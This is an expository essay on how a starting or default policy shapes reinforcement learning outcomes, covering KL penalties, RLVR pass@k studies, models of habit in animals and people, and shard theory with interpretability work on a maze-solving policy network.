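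The formula for the best penalised policy also shows how the base model affects accuracy. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then at α = 0.1 the reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the best penalised policy solves it 96% of the time. If the base model solves it once in a million attempts, the figure is only 2%.

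At α = 0.001, the ideal policy would almost certainly solve even the second problem. Developers who train models on maths often use weights this small or no penalty. With weights this small, the ideal policy's accuracy hardly depends on the base model. So if a trained model still fails on problems where its base model nearly always failed, the penalty is unlikely to be the reason.

### One attempt against 256

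*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) rewards a model when an automatic check finds that its answer is correct, such as when a program passes its tests. To test whether this adds abilities, researchers compare the trained and base models on *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A problem that a model solves on 1% of attempts adds little to its score at k = 1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

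Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 maths problems. They used no KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
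| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model far more likely to succeed on the first attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve with many attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in coding and visual reasoning. In a maths competition with 30 problems, one base model solved 23 given enough attempts, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

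Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 elementary maths problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained models' answers are less varied, but that explains only part of the gap. When the researchers sampled from the trained models more randomly, to match the base models' entropy, the base models still solved more problems given many attempts.

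Yue and colleagues' experiments show that RLVR training of the length they tested didn't turn practically unreachable answers into reachable ones. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that the base model bounds what RLVR can achieve. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so failing to solve a problem in 256 attempts doesn't mean the solution is strictly outside the model's support. The researchers acknowledge that an astronomical number of attempts would solve any problem.

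One reason is GRPO, the algorithm used in many of these experiments. For each problem, GRPO generates a group of answers and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every answer in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight answers per group, as in Yue and colleagues' training runs, a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts produces a useful group less than 1% of the time, while easier problems keep changing the same network.

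When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, first-attempt success stayed about the same, but success within 128 attempts fell considerably. One might expect the penalty to preserve rare solutions, since the best penalised policy keeps the base model's ratio between equally correct answers. They don't explain the result, and it comes from a single comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that a trained network behaves like the ideal policy.

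### When training goes on for longer

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities if it continues for long enough. The best-known example is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Yao and colleagues describe evidence from this line of work that long training reaches new regions of the solution space and sometimes produces correct solutions that the base model could not find in practice.

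They try to reconcile the two sides with their formula for the change in scores. Early in training, the model mostly produces its common answers, and the successful ones among them become more common. The probability of a rare but better way of solving the problem hardly changes, and may fall. Once a common answer is close to certain, its score almost stops rising. If the model then happens to try the better approach, that approach has a positive advantage and gains probability, while the common answer loses it. Training can therefore narrow a model's abilities at first and widen them later.

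The second stage works only if the model still occasionally tries the rare approach. Yao and colleagues therefore tested training only on answers that did worse than their group's average. Lowering the probability of a bad answer raises the probabilities of the others roughly in proportion to their current values, without singling out one successful answer. In their experiments, this method performed competitively and preserved much of the base model's variety.

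NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours and used 136,000 problems, including maths, code and logic puzzles. First-attempt scores improved by an average of 14.7% in maths and 54.8% on the logic puzzles. These scores alone don't show how many problems the original model could not solve even with repeated attempts.

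The NVIDIA team kept a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, but found that it increasingly dominated training and made the updates smaller. So they periodically replaced the default with a recent copy of the model being trained, which erases the penalty for the changes made so far. Like the trust-region penalty on Galashov and colleagues' walker, this penalty doesn't tie the policy permanently to the original model.

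### Staying close without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide some of the clearest evidence that a starting policy can affect the result even without a KL penalty. They trained a language model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can, using either supervised learning or reinforcement learning without this penalty. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier abilities than those trained with supervised learning.

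The amount of forgetting depended on how far the trained model had diverged from the original on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so many policies could be perfect. Reinforcement learning left the network close to the original, while supervised learning on an arbitrary set of correct labels moved it much further away. A simple curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models.

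They also calculated the set of correct labels that would change the original network least. Supervised learning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Keeping the final policy close to the original therefore protects the old abilities. Reinforcement learning tends to do this because the agent learns from its own outputs, making some of its existing behaviour more common instead of imitating someone else's.

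This favours the endpoint hypothesis, at least when a task has several equally good solutions. The small network could be trained until it stopped improving, so the difference wasn't just a result of stopping early. In the earlier example, the perfect policy closest to the default would keep the default's 5-to-1 ratio between lifting and pushing, whereas the scoring formula raised it to 33 to 1. In both cases, the final ratio depends on the starting policy.

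*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the lower forgetting to learning from the model's own outputs, not to the KL penalty. Supervised learning could get much of the same benefit if the training answers were regenerated at every pass through the data, but answers generated once by the original model weren't enough.

Comparing a tuned model with its default token by token shows in more detail where the model differs from its default. In 2023, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues took responses from models tuned to be helpful assistants and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. At most positions, the two models had the same top choice. The differences were mostly stylistic, such as transitional phrases and safety disclaimers. Similarly, the simulated walker's policy matched its default during a steady gait and departed from it when the walker had to turn.

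In a related comparison for maths, Yue and colleagues measured the *perplexity* of the trained model's answers under the base model, which is low when the base model assigns the tokens high probability. The perplexities were similar to those of the base model's own more typical answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the base model could already produce such reasoning, though they used only two problems.

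Perplexity can also stay low when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely under the base model, because it averages over all the tokens. If the base model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. Adding one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises it only to 1.12, but makes the base model 10,000 times less likely to write the whole answer. If that token begins the step that solves the problem, the trained model has learned something important despite the small change in perplexity.

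### What changes when developers drop the penalty

Many recent methods for training reasoning models, including DAPO and Oat-Zero, omit the KL penalty so that the model is free to move far from where it started. Yao and colleagues cite studies in which omitting the penalty did no harm when the other settings were well tuned. The NVIDIA team suggests that this applies mainly to base models with no further training. Their own model had already learned long chains of reasoning from a stronger model, and a small penalty kept its training stable and its outputs varied.

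*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on conversation and programming tasks with and without a penalty for diverging from the original model. With a fixed penalty, both divergence and reward levelled off. Without one, the reward rose at first but later fell suddenly as divergence rose sharply. So removing the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will reach the best unpenalised policy, even with more training.

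Their alternative has the original model lightly edit the trained model's responses, correcting faulty ones and leaving good ones unchanged. The trained model then learns from the edits that improve the reward. Both the reward and the divergence kept rising with this method. When the researchers added it to DAPO, average scores on four programming tests were 30.8% higher. The original model still acts as a kind of default, but because it edits what the trained model has written, it can allow large changes while discouraging nonsense.

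Nicolicioiu and colleagues give an example where even a slight preference in the starting policy decides where learning ends. They gave an agent 100 possible actions, with equal rewards in two separate regions. With any positive KL penalty, GRPO learned to use both regions. They also tested *self-distillation*, where a model learns to imitate the predictions it makes when shown one of its own correct answers. This agent ended up in whichever region its starting policy slightly favoured, and no penalty they tried prevented it.

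This happens because common answers are more likely to serve as examples, and each example mainly strengthens answers that resemble it. In a larger test, a language model had to find paths through graphs that had both short and long routes to the target. The self-distilled model did well on similar graphs but failed completely on graphs with fewer valid routes, even with many attempts, because it had come to rely on the easy routes.

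### Adding to the default

If the default limits what reinforcement learning can find, adding the missing behaviour to it should change the result. Cai and colleagues tried this on five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they let the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times, then chose ten problems it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten it couldn't solve within 256. A stronger model wrote solutions to these problems, and the model being trained learned from them before continuing with ordinary GRPO.

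On three maths tests, ordinary RLVR lowered the models' average success within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. The method with teacher solutions raised it by 9.8 points and also improved first-attempt success, using only about 60 worked solutions per model. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems its base model couldn't.

These gains fit well with path dependence. Rewards can make a correct answer more common only if the model already produces it occasionally, and a few demonstrations can be enough to make that happen. Posterior behavioural cloning does the same for robots by keeping plausible actions available when demonstrations are scarce.

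However, Cai and colleagues also changed which problems the models practised on, leaving out those the models could already solve. Some of the gain may have come from this better choice of problems. To isolate the effect of the default, one would have to train two copies of a model on the same problems with the same rewards, and give only one the teacher's solutions.

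## Default policies as a model of habit in people and animals

Researchers can test whether a default still affects behaviour after training by comparing agents that started from different defaults. Psychologists who study habits instead remove a trained animal's reason for acting and watch whether it carries on. Some cognitive scientists explain the results with the same KL penalty that roboticists use.

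### Outcome devaluation

In an *outcome devaluation* test, an animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food worthless to the animal, often by letting it eat its fill, and returns the animal to the lever. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before one test they could drink that flavour freely for 45 minutes, and before another they could drink a flavour they had never worked for. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. Fullness alone can't explain this difference, because the mice drank about the same amount both times.

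The lever delivers nothing during these tests, because otherwise a mouse could press it, taste the unwanted food and learn to stop. A mouse that stops without tasting the food again must have combined its knowledge that the lever produces this food with its knowledge that it no longer wants the food. Psychologists call such behaviour *goal-directed*, and behaviour that persists a *habit*.

When a mouse keeps pressing the lever after the food has been devalued, its behaviour is harder to interpret than when it stops. The mouse may have stored a high value for pressing, like an estimate of Q, which changes only once it presses and gets the devalued food. Pressing may instead have become its default in front of the lever, whatever the food is worth. Or the mouse may still want the food.

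A penalised agent shows how a default could cause persistence. Suppose the agent can press or rest, and it already knows that pressing is now worth 0. The formula for the best penalised policy gives these results:

| Default's probability of pressing | α | Value of resting | Probability of pressing after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 77% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6% |
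| 90% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 6% |

In the second row, the agent knows that the food is worthless but usually presses anyway, so persistence doesn't prove that an agent lacks knowledge of its goal. If resting were also worth nothing, the agent would follow its default policy exactly for any positive α.

Roboticists rarely run this test, though it would be easy to set up. They could train the kitchen robot to lift the kettle, set the reward for lifting to zero and record what it does before any further training. To separate the default's influence from an outdated critic's, they would also have to give the robot the correct new values.

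### A cost for overriding habits

Piray and Daw use Todorov's equations as a model of planning in the brain, which they call *linear reinforcement learning*. With α at 1, the values of all states come from a single formula:

exp(v) = M · P · exp(r).

Here r lists the rewards at the possible goals, and P contains the probability of stepping from each non-goal state directly to each goal. The matrix M, the *default representation*, measures how close the non-goal states are to each other for an agent that follows the default. Neither M nor P depends on r, so when a goal loses its value, the agent changes one entry in r and recalculates the values without new experience.

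Piray and Daw simulated a classic experiment in which rats explored a maze with food in two boxes and later received a shock in one of them. Both the rats and the model avoided the path to that box on their first attempt afterwards.

The model has no habits as long as its default is uniform. Piray and Daw add them by moving the default towards the agent's own choices. After the agent chooses action a, the update is

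π0(a|s) ← π0(a|s) + η · (1 − π0(a|s)),

and the probabilities of the other actions shrink to match. Reward doesn't appear in this rule. With the step size η that they use, 0.01, an agent that starts with two equally likely actions and always chooses the same one needs a value gap of 1.5α to override its default after 100 choices. It needs 5.7α after 500 choices and 10.7α after 1,000. The default's probability is already above 99% after 500 choices, but the habit keeps getting harder to override.

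In one simulation, the default policy learned from 1,000 trips to a goal in a building with four rooms. When the goal moved within the same room, an agent with this default did better than one with a uniform default. When the goal moved to another room, the agent with the learned default tended to enter the old room anyway and did worse than the agent with the uniform default.

The same penalty could explain the *Stroop effect*. If the word "red" appears in blue ink, people are slower and less accurate at naming the ink colour than at reading the word. In the model, reading is the default because people do it far more often, so naming the ink colour incurs a penalty. The model predicts that people will make fewer errors if a correct answer earns more, since a larger value gap can outweigh the default. An experiment with 20 people found fewer errors when money was at stake.

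Another of their examples comes closer to devaluation. Rats learned that a signal predicted a certain food, and separately learned to press a lever for that food. The signal later made them favour that lever, even when they were full. In the model, the signal shifts the default policy, which determines behaviour when there is no reward to gain. Piray and Daw acknowledge that these biases come from the KL penalty alone and would also appear in an agent that doesn't plan.

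### A default that has to be simple

Piray and Daw's default records choices separately for each state. But a habit usually covers many situations, so a model of habit should also explain which details the habit ignores. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, get this from the *minimum description length* principle. It favours the model M of some data D that minimises

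L(M) + L(D|M),

the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to recover the data from it. They treat the agent's policy as the data and its default as the model. Their agent, *minimum description length control* (MDL-C), maximises

E[R] − λ · [ L(π0) + L(π|π0) ],

where R is the total reward. The last term is the KL divergence from the default. The term before it is a cost for the complexity of the default itself.

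The agent consists of two recurrent networks, which have memory and are the same size. Both receive the current observation, the last action and the last reward. The control network chooses the actions and learns from reward minus 0.1 times its divergence from the default network. The default network learns from stored experience to reproduce the control network's action probabilities.

To keep the default policy simple, the algorithm multiplies each of the policy's weights by random noise and learns how much noise each weight should have. A complexity penalty pushes the noise up, because noisier weights carry less information, so a weight stays precise only if that helps enough in predicting the control network. Earlier methods relied on information asymmetry, with designers choosing which inputs to withhold from the default, whereas this default receives all the inputs and learns which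 to ignore.

In a navigation test, the agent started anywhere in a small building with four rooms, and a cue showed which of two corners was the goal. One corner was the goal in 90% of 30,000 training attempts. The trained agent could reach either corner, but when the researchers removed the control network and let the default policy act alone, it went only to the common goal. They compare this to people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who often end up at a familiar place instead of the one they were asked to find. A default policy that exactly matched the agent's average behaviour would have gone to the rare goal about one time in ten, so this one seems to have dropped that goal entirely.

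In the Stroop task, each input had three numbers, one each for the ink colour, the word and the instruction. The agent had to read the word in 80% of trials and name the ink colour in 20%. The default learned to attend only to the word, a simple rule that gives the right answer in 90% of trials because the word and ink matched in half of the ink-naming trials. In the remaining 10%, the control network had to override the default. It diverged most from the default in these trials and also responded most slowly.

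Response time here is the number of times the researchers had to present the stimulus before the control network reached about 80% confidence in its answer. When the agent could choose between sets of ink-naming trials, it preferred the set with fewer conflicts, as people do. The agent has a reason to avoid conflicts, since they incur penalties later.

Moskovitz and colleagues simulated *contingency degradation* rather than outcome devaluation. In this related test, pressing the lever stops making food more likely. At first, pressing gave a reward of 1 half the time, while resting always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing gave no reward for another 750 trials. The longer the agent had trained with the reward, the longer it kept pressing. Removing the default network weakened this effect, much as damage to a brain region linked to habit makes trained rats more flexible.

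The formula for the best penalised policy suggests that such a habit would fade gradually as the default learns. Once pressing is worth 0.1 less than resting, and if α is 0.1, the policy's odds of pressing are the default's odds divided by e. The default then moves towards the policy, which lowers the policy's odds again. Even if the default initially favours pressing by 1,000 to one, seven such rounds would bring the odds below even. In this idealised case, the default only delays the change, and it could have a permanent effect only if it stopped learning or if the two actions were equally valuable.

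The result from the two-stage choice task is less convincing. Psychologists often use this task to separate planning from repeating whatever was last rewarded, and they expected a planning system and a simpler system to show different patterns. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, the published version of the work, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) report that the two networks divided this way only with carefully chosen settings. With most settings, the networks showed mixtures of the patterns. People and animals show mixtures too, but a model that can produce so many patterns is hard to refute with this task.

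### One default for all situations

The simplest possible default ignores the situation completely. Lai and Gershman (2021) arrive at one in their work on *policy compression*, which starts from a limit on memory. A policy that responds differently to every state takes more memory than one that always does the same thing. They measure a policy's complexity by the mutual information between states and actions, and look for the policy with the highest reward whose complexity stays within a limit. *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set size effects* (2024) gives the solution:

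π*(a|s) ∝ P*(a) · exp( β · Q(s,a) ),

where P*(a) is the agent's own average probability of action a across all states. With β equal to 1/α, this is the best penalised policy for a default with no input. The agent is biased towards whatever it does most often, which produces *perseveration*, the tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of their results.

Suppose the light switch is to the left of the door in three rooms out of four, and a person visits all the rooms equally often. Reaching to the correct side is worth 1 and reaching to the wrong side is worth 0. Solving the formula gives these probabilities of reaching left:

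| α | Switch on the left | Switch on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 39% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At α = 0.5, most of the person's errors happen in the unusual room. With a uniform default, the person would reach to the wrong side 12% of the time in every room. At α = 1, it is no longer worth remembering which room is which, so the person always reaches left.

*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* reports three experiments that support this account. People preferred simpler policies and favoured actions that were common overall. Their policies became even simpler under time pressure. Models without a limit on complexity couldn't explain the results.

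The exact form of the penalty on complexity is less settled. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that a quadratic penalty fitted people's behaviour best. Each extra bit would then be penalised more than the last, so a fixed α would not describe a person across tasks of differing complexity.

Policy compression also differs from MDL-C in that it restricts the policy that acts, while MDL-C keeps only the default policy simple. MDL-C's control network can be as complicated as the task requires, as long as the reward justifies the penalty.

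### Habits without value

*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes two laws that the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed more than a century ago. The *law of effect* holds that actions followed by reward become more likely. The lesser-known *law of exercise* holds that people tend to repeat past actions, whether or not those actions were rewarded.

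Many computer models of habit follow the law of effect, storing a value for each action and updating it from reward. Kevin Miller, Elliot Ludvig and colleagues object that this conflicts with an older view of habits as the product of repetition. In 2019, Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Ludvig presented a model in which an action's habit strength grows each time the agent takes it, regardless of the action's value. A separate goal-directed system learns about rewards. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition, not reward* (2019), Shenhav says the basic implication is that repeating an action leads people to do it more. If habits were stored values, relearning the value of an outcome should be enough to change them.

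This looks like a rival to the default-policy models, but the learning rules are closely related. Suppose a default gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the agent takes action a, behavioural cloning changes the score of each action v in proportion to

1[v = a] − π0(v|s),

where the first term is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. An agent that applies this rule to its own behaviour is cloning itself, and the rule strengthens whatever it repeats. The MDL-C default copies the control network's probabilities instead of single actions. Without the complexity cost, its scores change in proportion to

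π(v|s) − π0(v|s),

which is the average of the first expression over the actions the agent might take. In the same states, both rules therefore move the default in the same direction on average. Moskovitz and colleagues likewise describe their rule as closely related to the value-free models. (Miller worked on both.)

Reward still matters, because it affects which actions the agent repeats. If one rat presses a lever 1,000 times for food and another presses it 1,000 times because a trainer guides its paw, a pure repetition rule gives both rats the same default. If the rats stored values instead, those values would differ, because the second rat has no reason to value pressing.

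The two accounts also differ on what happens if the first rat keeps pressing after the food stops. Each unrewarded press would lower a stored value but strengthen a habit based on repetition. This is hard to test cleanly because a goal-directed system would meanwhile be learning to stop pressing.

The same ambiguity applies to robots, because cloning and distillation both copy behaviour without measuring its value. A recording of people fidgeting could produce as strong a default as a recording of people earning rewards.

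Repetition itself seems to influence people. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* found that people were more likely to make choices they had made often before, regardless of reward. The effect was smaller than that of reward, and weaker in response times than in choices.

### A signal for repeated actions in mice

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. They measured dopamine, a chemical involved in learning, in a brain region called the tail of the striatum.

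The dopamine signal there behaved like an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the sound predicted it. The cloning rule above uses the same quantity. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had last made for the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar tone, the signal for the same movement grew. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the signal, although they did affect dopamine in another part of the striatum.

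To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers triggered dopamine release as mice chose one side in response to the sound that signalled it. The mice developed a bias towards that side over the session. Triggering dopamine release when the outcome arrived did not cause this bias. The mice also showed no preference for the stimulation in a separate test, so it probably didn't work as a reward.

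In simulations, a learner with only the action prediction error never learned the task, because it started by choosing at random and kept repeating that behaviour. A learner with only a reward signal did learn it, and a learner with both signals learned faster. Results from real mice fitted the simulations. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it consistently affected the mice's choices once they were right more than 65% of the time.

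Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that such a system could store a compressed default policy. Their evidence supports a value-free rule for learning it, at least in this region and task. Dopamine in the same region also responds to threats, and they don't yet know how the two functions are related.

### Doubts about the tests

Outcome devaluation experiments have shown that animals' goal-directed actions can turn into habits with long training. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this has been hard to reproduce in people, and that contingency degradation didn't detect habits in people either. MDL-C's extra persistence after long training therefore matches the animal experiments better than the human ones.

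Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem in *The evaluation of devaluation*. People may keep working for an outcome because the experimenter hasn't fully devalued it and they still want it, and researchers may mistake this for habit. In the lever example, if pressing were still worth 0.3 and resting 0.1, an agent with no habits would go on pressing. A convincing test has to measure how much the person still values the outcome.

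Different tests of habit can also give conflicting results. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared outcome devaluation with a *remapping* test, in which people have to give a new response to a familiar stimulus. The results diverged when people had to answer quickly. The comparison used separate groups of people and didn't vary the amount of training, so it can't show which test is better. It also allowed only two responses, so every mistake on a changed stimulus in the remapping test matched the old response, and a random slip looked the same as a habit. With four options, only a third of random mistakes would match the old response.

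## Shards, and how far learned defaults resemble them

Shard theory also explains behaviour by tendencies formed by past learning, but it covers values as well as habits. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, proposed it in 2022. They suggest that human values are *shards*, which past reinforcement has formed and which influence decisions when the context activates them. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers the person's reward system, which makes the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, more likely in similar situations.

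A shard can be much more trivial than what people usually call a value. Most people wouldn't list doughnuts among their values, so Pope and Turner would say that someone who tends to buy one when passing a bakery has a "doughnut shard". They and other shard theorists hope to predict the values of AI systems from their training.

### How reinforcement forms a shard

David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the research programme, describes the process in a baby:

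1. The baby's brain starts with random computations, so the baby moves at random. Eventually a lollipop ends up on its tongue.
2. The sugar triggers a hardwired reward circuit. This circuit can't recognise lollipops or plans, so it has to use a crude rule. It might strengthen every computation that ran in the last 30 seconds but not just before.
3. The strengthened computations become more likely to run when the same cues return. One that responds to a bright red disk by reaching for it will run again when the baby next sees a red lollipop. If this leads to sugar, the computation becomes stronger still.
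4. Computations link up. If crying brings the lollipop close enough to trigger reaching, the sugar strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Udell calls the separate pieces *subshards*.

The crude rule also strengthens any twitch that happened to come before the sugar. But twitches don't reliably lead to more sugar, so Udell expects them to persist only as isolated tics, if at all.

In this account, reward strengthens a computation without becoming its aim. The baby learns to reach for lollipops, not to seek activity in its reward circuit. Shard theorists expect shards to steer often towards whatever reinforced them, because a computation that leads there again is strengthened again. But this is a tendency, and it can persist after the reward is removed. The post *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* considers an agent whose designer changes the reward to zero everywhere. With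 some learning algorithms, training then stops changing the policy, so the agent behaves as before.

### Simple shards and scheming ones

In Udell's account, the simplest shard is a circuit that recognises a cue and outputs a fixed sequence of behaviour. Larger shards can use the agent's knowledge of the world and take account of what other shards will do.

Udell illustrates this with someone who has an offer from a prestigious law school but dislikes their own egotistical streak. Working in corporate law would reinforce that streak. The person's other shards currently have more influence, so the person turns down the offer. Udell gives the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin, even though it strongly activates the reward system. They foresee that taking it would create a shard that serves none of their other values.

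When shards coordinate badly, a person may alternate between avoiding bars and binge drinking. The drinking shard has little influence until the person sees a drink, and then it controls their behaviour.

Shard theorists often say that shards "bid" for actions or plans. A bid is a metaphor for how much a shard raises the probability of an action. Shard theorists haven't settled how an agent turns the bids into a decision.

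### Attempts to make the idea precise

Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, summarised shard theory in nine theses in late 2022. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later post, uses the same list to discuss models that reason in writing. Four of the theses matter most for a comparison with default policies:

- Shards make up an agent.
- They generally care about things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, more than about raw sensations or reward.
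- Active shards bid for plans in a way that reinforcement learning has shaped.
- The values an agent ends up with depend heavily on the path its training took.

Chan sympathised with much of this but found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying the shards in a given agent. He urged shard theorists to produce a formal model, even a toy one.

Millidge (2023), in *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, suggests a more concrete reading, in which shards are loosely coupled parts of a neural network that each produce some behaviour rewarded in the past. A part is more active the more the current state resembles those in which it earned reward. The active parts then compete through the function that turns the network's scores into probabilities.

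The *Atomic Claims* post describes the same competition as a sum. If shard i adds a score fᵢ(a,s) to action a in state s, then

log π(a|s) = f₁(a,s) + f₂(a,s) + … − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that outside the bakery, the smell of baking makes the doughnut shard add 2 to the score for going in, while a health shard adds 1 to the score for walking past. The person goes in with a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. On a day with no smell, the doughnut shard adds only 0.5, and the probability falls to 38%.

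Millidge describes other ways a network could work. In one, the network first analyses the situation, picks an abstract action such as "eat the lollipop", and then works out the movements. In another, the circuits are so entangled that every reward changes the whole network a little and nobody could separate it into shards. The evidence from other kinds of network was mixed. In image classifiers, the circuits that detect curves, fur and dogs depend heavily on one another, while researchers had found more separable circuits in language models. Millidge knew of almost no studies of the inside of large networks trained by policy gradients, the kind of reinforcement learning that shard theorists usually have in mind.

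Millidge also remarks that shard theory partly reinvents behaviourism, with agents that show conditioned behaviour instead of pursuing reward. One commenter disagreed, seeing an important difference between the two. A behaviourist can ignore what is inside the agent, whereas shard theory makes claims about it.

### A mouse that goes for the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for anything like shards in a trained network with 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through mazes. Turner supervised the project. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right.

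When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at some point, so the mouse had to choose. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

Three distances helped predict the mouse's choice: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese. A statistical model using these distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The model made over a third fewer errors than that baseline, but left many choices unexplained.

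The straight-line distance mattered even among mazes with the same number of steps to the cheese. An agent that only pursued discounted reward would have no reason to use that distance, since the mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a blog post on the project, describes a mouse that makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but won't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

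Heading for the corner can't have maximised reward in training, because the cheese could be on any free square in the region. The team argues that the network learned several tendencies, not all of which would have earned the most reward by themselves, rather than one mistaken goal that happened to fit the training mazes. The tendencies are also messier than the names "cheese" and "corner" suggest, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither.

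### Eleven channels and one edited number

Halfway through the network, 128 *channels* each hold a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that forms a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels whose positive values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it.

They tested these channels by replacing their values with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was somewhere else. So the channels affect behaviour mainly by carrying the cheese's location, though they seem to carry a little other information too.

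The researchers then changed a single number out of 32,768, setting one position in one channel to +5.5. The mouse often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked better for places near the route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

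In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese, then subtracted that difference from its activity as the mouse moved through the maze. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the mouse more strongly towards the top right, and the two edits didn't interfere with each other, as expected if separate influences add up. However, adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner, so a simple sum can't be the whole explanation.

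### Does the mouse want the cheese or just locate it?

A commenter on the blog post asked why the team described the best-studied of these channels as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Similarly, someone who learns that the bakery has moved will walk to the new address, though their desire for doughnuts hasn't changed.

Some of the team's results fit this objection. Subtracting the cheese difference often made the mouse behave as if there were no cheese in the maze. A difference recorded in one maze also worked in another if the cheese was in the same place, but usually failed otherwise.

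The team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target, including whatever represents the target's location. They added that different channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The commenter agreed that motivation has to consist of simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans.

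*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shows how easily an observer can mistake how an agent perceives its goal for what it prefers. Earlier maze agents seemed to prefer objects with the goal's colour to objects with its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, tested them in over 10 million episodes, and traced the apparent preference to how the agents had learned to detect the goal.

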